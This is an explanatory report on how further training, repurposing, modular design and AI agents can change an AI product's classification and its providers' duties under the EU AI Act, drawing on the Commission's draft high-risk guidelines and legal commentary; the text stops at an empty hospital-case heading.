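# How Changes in Deployment Alter an AI System's Regulatory Status

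## What the law classifies: models, systems and uses

Under the European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024, the duties that apply to an AI product depend on its maker's intended use and on how general and capable the underlying technology is. Companies keep changing AI products after release by training them further, connecting them to other software or finding new uses for them. Any of these changes can move a product from light to heavy regulation, and the heavier duties may then fall on a company that did not build the original product.

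Suppose two companies build products on the same large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write and answer questions. One sells a writing assistant that drafts and corrects letters. That company has to let users know that they are dealing with an AI, and it has few other duties. The other company's recruiting tool gives the model a job description and a batch of CVs and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. Schnurr (2026) uses this tool in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, an issue paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, to show that choosing recruitment as the purpose is enough to make the company the provider of a high-risk system, even if nothing technical in the model changes.

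The remaining company sells an office agent that plans its own steps, reads files and operates other programs. The agent's legal status is unsettled. Schnurr notes that such an agent may do work that would be high-risk in a purpose-built product, even though nobody gave it that purpose, and thinks the existing rule on changes of purpose fits this case poorly. The law firm Arthur Cox reads draft guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, as extending high-risk status to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

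The trained network that all three companies share is an AI model. Each of the three products is an AI system, meaning a usable product or service that combines a model with an interface, instructions, tools and safeguards. The products differ in their deployment configuration, which covers any further training, the standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), the tools and data it can reach, and its autonomy, safeguards, users and purpose.

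### Two tracks

The Act regulates systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The two sets of rules apply in parallel.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page sorts systems into four levels of risk, with examples. Nine practices are illegal, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, "nudification" apps. Many ordinary systems are subject to no specific duties, and some only to transparency duties. Most of the difficulty is with the high-risk level, which a system can reach in two ways under Article 6.

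The product route, in Article 6(1) and Annex III's counterpart for products, Annex I, covers an AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Software for robot-assisted surgery is an example. The use route, in Article 6(2) and Annex III, covers systems intended for a listed use, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who can have a loan. A provider may argue under Article 6(3) that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work, but it must document that judgement and register the system.

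Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use that the provider intends, based on its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider makes the first judgement and national authorities supervise it. The Commission would treat a system marketed for almost any use as intended for high-risk uses too, even if the provider does not mention them.

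The product route has become somewhat narrower. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, removed from the "safety component" category any software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An image-recognition model that counts passengers so that a lift runs more efficiently would normally fall outside the category, but the same model would probably fall within it if the manufacturer used it to stop the doors closing on people. The Omnibus also moved machinery into the group of products, including cars, aircraft and trains, whose AI requirements are set through their own sector's legislation.

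The law classifies models regardless of their purpose. Article 3(63) covers an AI model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many different systems. Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission uses an indicator based on whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and can generate language, images or audio. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier Commission working paper had suggested 10^22, a tenth of the figure in the final guidelines. Because the figure is only an indicator, a model that exceeds it but can do only one narrow task does not meet the legal definition.

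Article 51 adds a higher class, the general-purpose AI (GPAI) model with systemic risk, for models with the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the indicator for generality. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

A product can therefore come under both tracks, one of them or neither.

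| Product | Model track | System track |
|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool on a large language model | Duties for the model's developer | High-risk; duties for the tool's provider |
| Writing assistant on the same model | Duties for the model's developer | Not high-risk; transparency duties |
| Credit-scoring program trained only on loan records | None, because the model does a single task | High-risk |
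| Spam filter trained only on email | None | No high-risk duties |

Two identical tools can even have different supervisors. If the model's developer also sells the CV-ranking tool, the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees GPAI models, supervises the tool too. If an unrelated company builds the tool, a national market surveillance authority supervises it. National authorities supervise some systems in either case, including those in Annex I products and in critical infrastructure.

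### Providers, deployers and modifiers

Duties depend on a person's or company's role. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. An employer that buys a CV-ranking tool is a deployer, while one that builds the tool for its own personnel department is both provider and deployer. *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that companies frequently hold several roles.

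The provider of a high-risk system has by far the most duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and make the system adequately accurate and secure. It also needs a quality management system and must complete a conformity assessment before the first sale. Afterwards it must monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. The deployer has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the system's logs and, in many cases, tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

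Providers of GPAI models have different duties. They must document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

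A downstream modifier is anyone other than the original provider who changes a model or system after release. Modifiers have no duties simply because they modify, but they can become providers by doing so. For systems, Article 25(1) lists three ways this happens: putting one's own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or giving another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For models, the Commission looks mainly at how much computation the modifier used, and its indicator is one third of the amount used for the original model.

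### Conformity assessment

A conformity assessment is how a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself, without an outside inspector. The provider of a CV-ranking tool, for example, checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. If a change to the system requires a new assessment, the provider repeats these steps.

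Within Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or infer emotions, can require a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess conformity. For products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own legislation. That procedure also covers the AI requirements and often involves an outside assessment.

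Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by the outside body if it follows harmonised standards, the official technical specifications that give a presumption of compliance. The European Union kept that option for products containing high-risk AI, provided the manufacturer also applies harmonised standards or common specifications (a substitute the Commission can adopt) covering all the AI requirements for the system itself. That condition is very hard to meet at present. In October 2026 the European Parliament counted one published standard, which concerns the provider's quality management. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and were still working on the rest.

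GPAI models have no conformity assessment. Their providers can rely on a code of practice, but this does not carry the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. A general chat assistant also has no conformity assessment if its provider has not classed it as high-risk. This matters when somebody changes the product. A regulator can compare a changed CV-ranking tool with the version its provider assessed. Schnurr observes that such a chat assistant has no assessed baseline for this comparison, and that a regulator can only ask whether it has acquired a high-risk purpose.

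### Where the model ends and the system begins

All of this assumes that one can tell a change to the model from a change to the system, but the Act only partly explains the difference. It defines an AI system in Article 3(1) and a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63), but the second definition uses the term "AI model", which no article defines. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

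For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and closely related terms, but only 43 of "AI model", many of which were derivative or described only a subtype. Most regulatory definitions go back to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, and they argue that its successive wordings worsened the confusion over these terms.

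One proposal for today's neural networks is that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and its architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On this view, a company that rewrites the system prompt, connects a new tool or removes an output filter changes the system but not the model. Fine-tuning changes the model, because further training on new data changes its parameters. Whether a company has modified the model or only the system determines which legal test comes first, since modifying a model raises a question about computation, while modifying a system raises questions about purpose and compliance.

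Engineers can apply the proposal, but it fits adapters less neatly. An adapter is a small set of additional trained parameters that a company attaches to a model without altering the original ones. Because an adapter consists of parameters, adding one suggests a change to the model, yet the company can detach it like any other component. A more basic objection is that risk comes from the whole configuration. If a developer relied on an output filter when it judged a product safe, removing the filter raises the risk even though no parameter changes. A clear boundary therefore settles who is responsible for what, but it doesn't show which changes are dangerous.

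Sun and colleagues support their case with real disputes, some more useful than others. In the Chinese AlienChat case, a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the application, whose own components had elicited the output, rather than the underlying model, so the ruling directly addresses the boundary between the two. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority stopped ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. The remedy applied to the system, while the data may have remained embedded in the model. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was separate from its database of faces. That dispute is weaker evidence because, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, where the company could operate depended mostly on differences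 in privacy law.

### Dates and guidance

The AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application; the Commission can enforce the GPAI rules and impose fines |
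| 2 August 2027 | GPAI models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products |

If the first unit of a type of high-risk system reached the market before the relevant date, the provider can go on selling that type without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as its design does not change significantly. A company that starts selling a CV-ranking tool in March 2027 and never redesigns it could still be exempt in 2029, while a competitor that launches a similar tool in January 2028 would have to meet all the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

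The European Commission has completed only some of its guidance on the Act. Its guidelines on what counts as an AI system date from 6 February 2025, and *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) describes them as non-binding. The guidelines on GPAI models became final on 18 July 2025, and those on transparency on 20 July 2026. The Act required guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May 2026, and they are still not final. Businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

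The Commission has yet to publish the two sets of guidelines that matter most for changed products. In its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, it promised one set on responsibilities along the value chain, which Article 25 covers, and another on substantial modification. These guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until they are published, a company planning an update for 2028 has to work from the articles themselves and a draft that may still change.

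## A new purpose: how an unchanged assistant becomes high-risk

A company can change an AI system's regulatory status without changing its code. Under Article 25(1)(c) of the AI Act, anyone who repurposes a system that is not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the provider of a high-risk system. From 2 December 2027, when the rules for Annex III uses begin to apply, that can include a firm that bought an ordinary office assistant and started using it for one of those purposes.

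### The steps in Article 25(1)(c)

The rule applies to AI systems that are already on the market or in service and are not high-risk, expressly including general-purpose systems such as chat assistants. If someone other than the original provider, usually a customer, changes the intended purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk under Article 6, that person takes on the duties of a provider, including the conformity assessment.

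For most office software, high-risk status depends on Annex III. The annex names eight areas, such as education and employment, but only the specific uses listed under them are high-risk, and the European Commission describes that list as exhaustive. For instance, an assistant that answers new employees' questions about company policy relates to employment but does not normally match any listed use.

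Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose depends on what the provider has written and said about the system. A customer that repurposes an assistant for its own staff has usually published nothing about the new use, so the evidence would have to come from inside the company, perhaps from a prompt template or an instruction to the personnel department. The Act calls predictable use outside the intended purpose "reasonably foreseeable misuse". An employee who ignores company policy and asks the assistant to score applicants is probably misusing it, whereas a company that tells its recruiters to do this has given the assistant a new purpose. The case is much less clear if recruiters do it every week and their manager knows but has never approved it.

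A system can still be high-risk if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission reasons in its draft guidelines that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. A provider also has to classify the system before releasing it, so it cannot wait to see how people use it.

### Three uses of one assistant

Schnurr tests the rule on a chat assistant whose maker has not sold it for any high-risk purpose. The CV-ranking tool described in the previous section is clearly high-risk because Annex III, point 4(a), lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission also considers a tool high-risk if it picks a "top 5" or sorts applicants into high and low fit, even if recruiters can override it, because its output is the main input to their decision. The company that builds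 the tool is its provider even if it never sells the tool. A national authority may supervise the tool, although the AI Office supervises the original assistant.

Schnurr then supposes that a company licenses the assistant for all its employees, including the personnel department, without anyone building a tool. Personnel staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this use is closely enough connected to recruitment to make the company a provider.

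Part of the uncertainty is about which tasks count as high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft, software that converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories may be doing only preparatory work, and software that displays an applicant's unaltered employment history may fall outside the category altogether. Software that assesses how well a profile matches the job, or produces competence profiles that affect the shortlist, is high-risk. The software does not have to decide who gets the job; an appreciable influence on the process is enough. A table of five applicants' degrees is therefore fairly unlikely to be high-risk, while a comparison of the same applicants against the job description looks like an evaluation.

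Summaries are harder to classify because the model has to leave something out to shorten a CV. The Commission does not consider a system to be performing a narrow procedural task if it labels material as more or less useful to the decision. If a summary omits a professional qualification, the applicant could miss out on an interview even though the system gave no score.

It is also unclear whether anyone has changed the assistant's purpose, since staff may come to rely on it through habit, without a decision by the company. Schnurr asks the Commission to cover this situation in its guidance and warns that a low threshold for a change of purpose could turn many ordinary customers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate regulation. An employer whose two recruiters paste CVs into a chat window would need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity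 assessment for a product it cannot inspect. With a high threshold, applicants would have the least protection where the use is informal and nobody has tested it. Under the present text, a company-wide template for comparing candidates against a job description probably counts as a change of purpose, while an occasional summary probably does not.

In Schnurr's teaching case, university staff use the assistant to draft assignments and exam questions from their course materials and to write model answers. They then grade students' work by hand against those answers. Annex III, point 3(b), covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, and Schnurr again finds the connection between the assistant's use and this category uncertain.

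The European Commission reads point 3(b) as covering summative assessment, which counts towards a grade or qualification, but not feedback that only helps students learn. An exam is summative, but here the assistant does not evaluate anyone's answers. The Commission's draft contains two similar examples. A program that checks a teacher's exam for grammatical errors and ambiguous wording falls within point 3(b) but qualifies for an exception, because it improves finished work without altering its content or difficulty. A program that suggests questions for judging whether a student is ready for a course also qualifies for an exception, as preparatory work, although that example concerns the neighbouring point 3(c). The second program is the closer comparison because writing an exam goes well beyond checking one.

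It is harder to argue that writing the model answers is only preparation, because they set the standard for marking and a single error could affect the mark of every student in the course. Still, the assistant does not process students' work or assess individuals, so the teaching case is less likely to be high-risk than the comparison of job applicants. That would change if a teacher pasted in students' answers and asked for marks, because the draft lists systems that propose exam grades as high-risk.

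| Use of the same assistant | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants from their CVs | High-risk | It evaluates candidates |
| Comparing applicants against a job description | Probably high-risk if the company has adopted the practice | The comparison influences the shortlist |
| Summarising single CVs on request | Uncertain, probably not high-risk if occasional | The summary may shape the decision, but the company may not have set a new purpose |
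| Loading CV data into a searchable database | Not high-risk, by exception | The task is limited and does not assess anyone |
| Writing exam questions and model answers | Probably not high-risk | The assistant does not evaluate students |
| Proposing marks for exam answers | High-risk | The marks count towards a grade |

### Assistants sold for everything

In all these cases the maker sold an assistant that was not high-risk, and any change came from the customer. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, an assistant could be high-risk before any customer has done anything with it. The paragraph covers systems with several purposes, including general-purpose systems. The European Commission would consider everything the provider publishes or agrees about such a system, from instructions and contracts to advertising. If this material presents the system as broadly useful across contexts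 and functions, and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly where the system is capable of them and they are reasonably foreseeable.

A clause in the terms of service is not enough to prevent this. Suppose a company's terms forbid using its assistant in hiring, but its website carries a testimonial from a recruiter and its prompt library includes a template for comparing applicants. Under the Commission's approach, the clause would fail because the other material promotes the forbidden use. Limits on use must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. The Irish law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* warns makers of general-purpose systems and office "copilots" that contractual exclusions will not protect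 them unless they are backed up in practice.

Paragraph 12 also affects who has to comply, because Article 25(1)(c) applies only to a system that is not yet high-risk. If a general assistant is already high-risk, an employer that ranks CVs with it is using it for one of its deemed purposes. The employer may then remain a deployer, with much lighter duties, as long as it does not substantially modify the system or put its own name on it. If the maker has effectively excluded recruitment, an employer that uses the assistant for ranking anyway becomes the provider. Customers therefore have good reason to read the maker's usage policy and advertising before buying. The draft does not resolve what happens if the maker has wrongly treated its assistant as not high-risk and the customer has relied on that.

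### The argument over paragraph 12

The obvious criticism is that paragraph 12 covers too much. Makers of general assistants advertise them as useful for many tasks, and any capable language model can rank CVs or mark essays. Taken literally, the paragraph would make most general assistants high-risk until their makers rewrote their materials. Compliance would also be hard to define for such a product. The Commission notes that the intended purpose matters for assessing compliance as well as for classification, so a maker might have to show that one assistant was accurate enough for hiring, exam marking and credit scoring.

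The wording of the Act gives critics some support. Article 3(12) ties a system's purpose to what the provider intends, and the Act treats foreseeable use outside that purpose as misuse. Paragraph 12 of the draft uses foreseeability to widen the purpose itself, although the European Commission distinguishes the two ideas two paragraphs earlier. Article 25(1)(c) also includes general-purpose systems among those that are not high-risk until someone repurposes them, a mention that would have little effect if most of them were high-risk already. In a footnote on recruitment, the Commission accepts that software for assessing tenders does not become high-risk merely because it could in theory assess an offer from a self-employed person.

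Schnurr does not discuss paragraph 12 directly, but his argument about proportionality applies to it because general-purpose systems are designed for many tasks. He wants guidance on when such a system can be used in a high-risk area without becoming high-risk itself. CERRE's series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in what that guidance says, though the paper states that they are not responsible for its contents.

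The argument for paragraph 12 is that without it, every maker would exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service and could still sell to recruiters, schools and banks. The duties would then fall on customers, who cannot inspect the training data and often have nobody able to carry out an assessment. Article 3(12) already counts sales material and public statements as evidence of a system's purpose, so looking beyond the terms of service is consistent with the Act. Makers can still avoid the duties by setting real limits on use and describing them consistently.

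These arguments are convincing where a maker promotes a high-risk use and disclaims it in the small print. They are weaker, and the objection based on Article 25(1)(c) is stronger, where a maker sells a general assistant and says nothing about recruitment or exams. A final version could distinguish the two situations by requiring some sign that the maker encouraged the use.

The Commission has said it will adopt the final text of the guidelines by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The guidelines are not binding, but they are the most detailed indication so far of how regulators are likely to classify systems, as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) notes. Secure Privacy advises companies that depart from them to keep a written record of their reasons.

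### Narrowing the purpose

To keep its assistant out of the high-risk category, a maker has to describe the same narrower product everywhere. It would name the excluded uses in its instructions and usage policy, and remove testimonials and templates that contradict those exclusions. Paragraph 12 concerns how the maker describes and presents the system, and does not expressly require the maker to block the excluded uses. It is uncertain whether a ban also needs technical safeguards. Schnurr raises that question about a related rule, under which a maker that has clearly prohibited high-risk changes does not have to help a customer that makes one.

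A customer can also restrict what its staff do with the assistant. In recruitment, the European Commission would allow systems to book interviews, acknowledge applications, check a lawyer's bar membership against the official register and organise CV data in a searchable database. These tasks fall within the recruitment use but are covered by an exception. A program that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements, or one that helps applicants adapt their own CVs, falls outside the recruitment use. A provider relying on an exception has to document its reasoning and register the system, which is not required for a tool outside Annex III.

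### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) contains four exceptions for Annex III uses, and a system needs to meet only one. They do not apply to AI in regulated products. The exceptions rest on the idea that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and the European Commission would interpret them narrowly. A provider cannot rely on arguing that its system seems harmless, because there is no separate, general test of risk.

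| Exception | Example that can qualify | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as useful or less useful |
| Improving completed human work | Checking a finished exam for unclear wording | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Flagging a teacher's unusual marks for human review | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
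| Preparatory task | Pointing a benefits officer to the relevant law | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

A small change in function can remove an exception. One of the Commission's examples is a program that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter supplies the duties and the required qualifications, the program performs a narrow procedural task. If the program works out the qualifications itself from a general description of the job, it is high-risk, because it now helps to determine who can apply successfully. A firm could make that change by removing the qualifications field from the form its recruiters fill in.

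The exceptions do not apply to a system that profiles people. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or interests. The European Commission gives the example of software that assigns pupils to schools using their home address, whether their siblings attend and the places available. The rule also covers people other than applicants, so a tool that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring loses its exception if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Simply grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

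This limit affects the recruitment assistant because a comparison that evaluates applicants' suitability will usually be profiling. When it is, the company cannot argue that the comparison was only preparation for a human decision. In recruitment, the exceptions mostly apply to systems that handle applicants' data without evaluating the applicants.

The Commission does not apply its own limits consistently. In one example, a person supervising an online test suspects a student of cheating and asks an AI system to confirm or reject the suspicion. The system analyses the student's keystrokes and mouse movements and reports whether they are consistent with cheating. The draft guidelines give this system an exception on the ground that it improves completed human work. Yet the supervisor has only a suspicion, and the automated report looks very much like profiling. Providers would be unwise to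 rely on this example before the guidelines are final.

### Records and wrongly classified systems

A provider that relies on an exception must document its assessment before releasing the system. The European Commission expects the document to describe the intended purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, state which exception applies and why, and explain why the system does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in the EU database.

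The AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), removed two items from the registration form: the short summary of the provider's grounds and the list of member states where the system is available. The provider still has to state which exception it relies on. The public can therefore see that a company claims, for example, that its system performs only a preparatory task, but cannot read its reasons in the database. National authorities can request the full assessment.

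The duties to document and register may not apply when a customer relies on the exception, because they fall on providers. If a personnel department's use of an assistant falls within Annex III but counts as preparatory, the assistant does not become high-risk, and Article 25(1)(c) does not make the company a provider. The assistant's maker never intended the use, so it may have nothing to record. On this reading, nobody has to document a use that is close to being high-risk. A cautious company would still write down its reasoning, since it would have to explain itself if an authority later disagreed.

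Article 80 deals with exceptions that a provider has claimed wrongly. A market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for the systems it supervises, can evaluate the system. If it concludes that the system is high-risk, it can require the provider to bring it into compliance and take corrective action. The authority can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules. Article 80 does not cover a maker that denies having any Annex III purpose, so an authority would have to use its general market surveillance powers against such a maker.

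Schnurr notes that if a provider classes its system as not high-risk, the Act's rules on substantial modification and on testing high-risk systems in real conditions do not apply to its later tests and updates. If an authority rejects the classification, it may question those updates as well as the original release.

### Staying just outside the category

Some firms will avoid the high-risk category by giving up high-risk uses. Others may make a smaller change that alters the system's classification but leaves its effect on people much the same. The Commission's draft rules out some of these smaller changes but leaves room for others.

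The European Commission does not accept employee approval of each result as a way to avoid high-risk status. It gives the example of a background-checking system that marks some applicants as high-risk, so that the employer may push them down the list or exclude them before a caseworker opens their files. Human review is formally part of the process, but the system still heavily influences who advances.

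Firms can also change who receives the output. Software that ranks job seekers for an employment agency is high-risk, but the same matching program can also rank vacancies for a job seeker, which is outside the recruitment use if only the job seeker sees the recommendations. If a company started with the service for job seekers and later sold the match scores to employers, the system would become high-risk at that point, even if the program had not changed.

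Other boundaries depend on whom the system assesses, or when. The Commission treats sole traders as natural persons, but in its draft, a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business does not count as evaluating a natural person if it uses only business data. Software that monitors students for cheating during a supervised test is high-risk, but software that checks submitted homework for plagiarism is not. A university could avoid the listed use for test monitoring by replacing a supervised test with a take-home assignment, though a system that graded the assignment would still be high-risk if the grade counted.

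A maker might instead sell a general tool for comparing documents, prohibit high-risk uses, and let each employer supply the CVs and scoring criteria. If the prohibition is genuine, the employer becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c). But if the maker's advertising shows recruiters how to set up the tool, paragraph 12 would probably make the maker the provider of a high-risk system.

A customer that repurposes a 2026 assistant for a high-risk use in 2028 has a weak claim to the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market before 2 December 2027. Even if the assistant itself has never changed, it was not a high-risk system when the rules began to apply. A company that starts ranking CVs with its assistant before that date has a better claim, at least until the assistant's next major redesign.

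The last arrangement divides a high-risk system into modules that each look harmless. One module might extract data from CVs, another compare qualifications and a third rank the results. The European Commission would assess them together if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, even if one module would qualify for an exception on its own. A function that is separable and does not feed into the decision can keep its exception.

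## Agents and chains of systems

The Commission aimed its rule on modules at firms that split up a high-risk system so that each part looks harmless. AI agents can cause the reverse problem by assembling a high-risk process from ordinary office tools while carrying out a vague request, even though nobody at the company planned one.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of steps with little human involvement between them. The AI Act does not define the term. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies the features that matter as breaking a goal into smaller tasks, calling outside tools such as email or databases, acting without step-by-step approval, changing things outside the system and adjusting the plan to the results. They conclude that agents are AI systems under the Act, and that an agent's status depends on where it operates, what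 it does and whose rights it affects.

The software around a model, called scaffolding, limits what an agent can do. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model, a control layer and an environment. The control layer defines the tools, permissions and memory, so the same model can carry different risks in different products. For example, a model without permission to write files cannot damage them. An assistant with access to a company's recruitment mailbox can turn applicants down, while one without access can at most comment on CVs that someone pastes in.

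### Filling a vacancy

Suppose a manager types "fill the vacancy in accounts" into an office agent that can use the company's email, calendar, applicant database and web browser. The agent writes a job description, advertises the post, searches professional networks for candidates and reads the 120 applications. It books interviews with six applicants and sends rejections to the other 114. The agent's maker sold it for office work and consistently excluded recruitment, so the Commission's rule on deemed purposes does not apply.

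The European Commission's draft classification guidelines discuss most of these steps separately. The table shows how a tool built for only one of them would be classified.

| Step | Status of a tool that does only this |
|---|---|
| Writing a job description from qualifications that the manager supplied | Not high-risk, by exception |
| Selecting which social media users see the advertisement, based on their characteristics | High-risk |
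| Searching professional sites and CV databases for matching people | High-risk |
| Comparing applications with the job and choosing six | High-risk |
| Booking the interviews | Not high-risk, by exception |

The European Commission considers recruitment to begin when an employer starts identifying potential applicants, even before any formal procedure. The agent therefore enters a listed use when it starts searching for candidates. Advertising can bring it in even earlier if the agent targets ads using profiles of individual users, which is always high-risk. Ads placed according to a website's content, such as on an accounting forum, fall outside the listed use.

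In the Commission's view, the agent's status would not change if the manager told it to ask for approval before each step. Human involvement can still be evidence that a task is narrow or preparatory, or that it only improves work a person has already finished. Choosing six applicants out of 120 fits none of these descriptions. Similarly, the Commission considers that the listed use for decisions about existing staff covers cases where a manager formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output.

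Approval may still matter, because a manager who clicks "approve" on a list of 114 rejections knows that the agent has been selecting applicants. The company would then find it harder to argue that nobody chose to use AI for recruitment.

### Why Article 25(1)(c) fits badly

Under the wording now in force, as published on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk *Article 25* page, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes a provider if "they modify the intended purpose" of a system so that it becomes high-risk. The rule therefore applies only if a person or company made the change, so the agent itself cannot be the "they". In the vacancy example, the manager asked for a result and left the method to the software. The IT department may have opened the applicant database to the agent only so that staff could look up phone numbers, and the maker excluded recruitment altogether.

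The rule also requires a purpose that somebody intended. Evidence of that purpose is usually written, but an agent's plan may exist only while it works on a task. Classification also comes before release, yet the same agent might rank applicants one day and order stationery the next.

These problems are more serious for some requests than for others. "Fill the vacancy" is a recruitment goal, so an authority could reasonably find that the company had chosen to recruit with the agent. Other requests have no obvious connection to a listed use. An agent asked to clear a manager's inbox might find forty job applications and reject the weakest. An agent asked to cut overtime might assign shifts according to each worker's attendance record, which comes close to another listed use, allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour. In these cases it is much harder to identify anyone who chose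 the high-risk purpose.

Schnurr also finds the rule poorly suited to agents and describes a case in which the maker of a general assistant adds tool use and planning after release. Article 25(1)(c) does not cover this update because it applies only to parties other than the original provider. The maker would have to classify its product again, but the classification may not change if the maker still intends the assistant only for office work.

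In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) trace the difficulty to assumptions behind the Act as a whole. Its drafters tacitly assumed that a system's boundary can be drawn at deployment, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that the people responsible for it have clearly separate roles. These assumptions may suit a credit-scoring program, but they fit poorly with software that plans its own actions. Gardhouse et al. also consider it unsettled whether authorities may look beyond a provider's stated purpose to how people actually use an agent, although they welcome the draft guidelines as a much-needed clarification.

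### Linked actions in the draft guidelines

The Commission's main statement on agents is in paragraph 75 of the draft. Under this paragraph, modules that jointly influence a decision count as a single system. The same rule applies to agentic systems that interact through linked actions, provided that the actions "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose".

The word "intended" limits this rule considerably. Two paragraphs later, the European Commission equates intended use with the purpose the provider has defined, and states that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III unless that purpose includes a listed use. Paragraph 75 therefore covers a hiring product whose maker has split the work among a search agent, a comparison agent and an email agent. It does not clearly cover an office agent that starts rejecting applicants while clearing an inbox, because nobody intended the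 linked actions to serve a high-risk purpose.

Lawyers have read the paragraph more broadly. In Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*, Wesley Horion welcomes it for preventing artificial segmentation and concludes that classification must reflect a system's configuration and combined impact as deployed. That would be a sensible rule for agents, but it goes further than the draft, under which the provider's intention before release still decides the classification.

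BSA, a software trade association, makes the opposite complaint, arguing that the Commission would gut the Act's risk-based approach by removing exceptions from components simply because they form part of a complex system. BSA wants a program that performs a narrow procedural task to keep its exception when a company connects it to a larger system.

The objection is not very persuasive against paragraph 75, because that paragraph removes the exception only where the configuration influences key aspects of a decision in a high-risk use. Paragraph 76 also keeps the exception for separable functions, which would normally include a calendar tool that books interviews after a recruiter has chosen the candidates.

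Paragraph 90 is more open to criticism because it removes the exception from any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating the condition about influencing a decision. On a literal reading, the calendar tool would lose its exception as soon as an agent could call it. This may be a drafting mistake, since the paragraph cites paragraph 72, which is about natural persons, when the relevant rule is in paragraph 75. The Commission could answer much of BSA's complaint by repeating paragraph 75's condition in paragraph 90.

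### Four systems in a hospital

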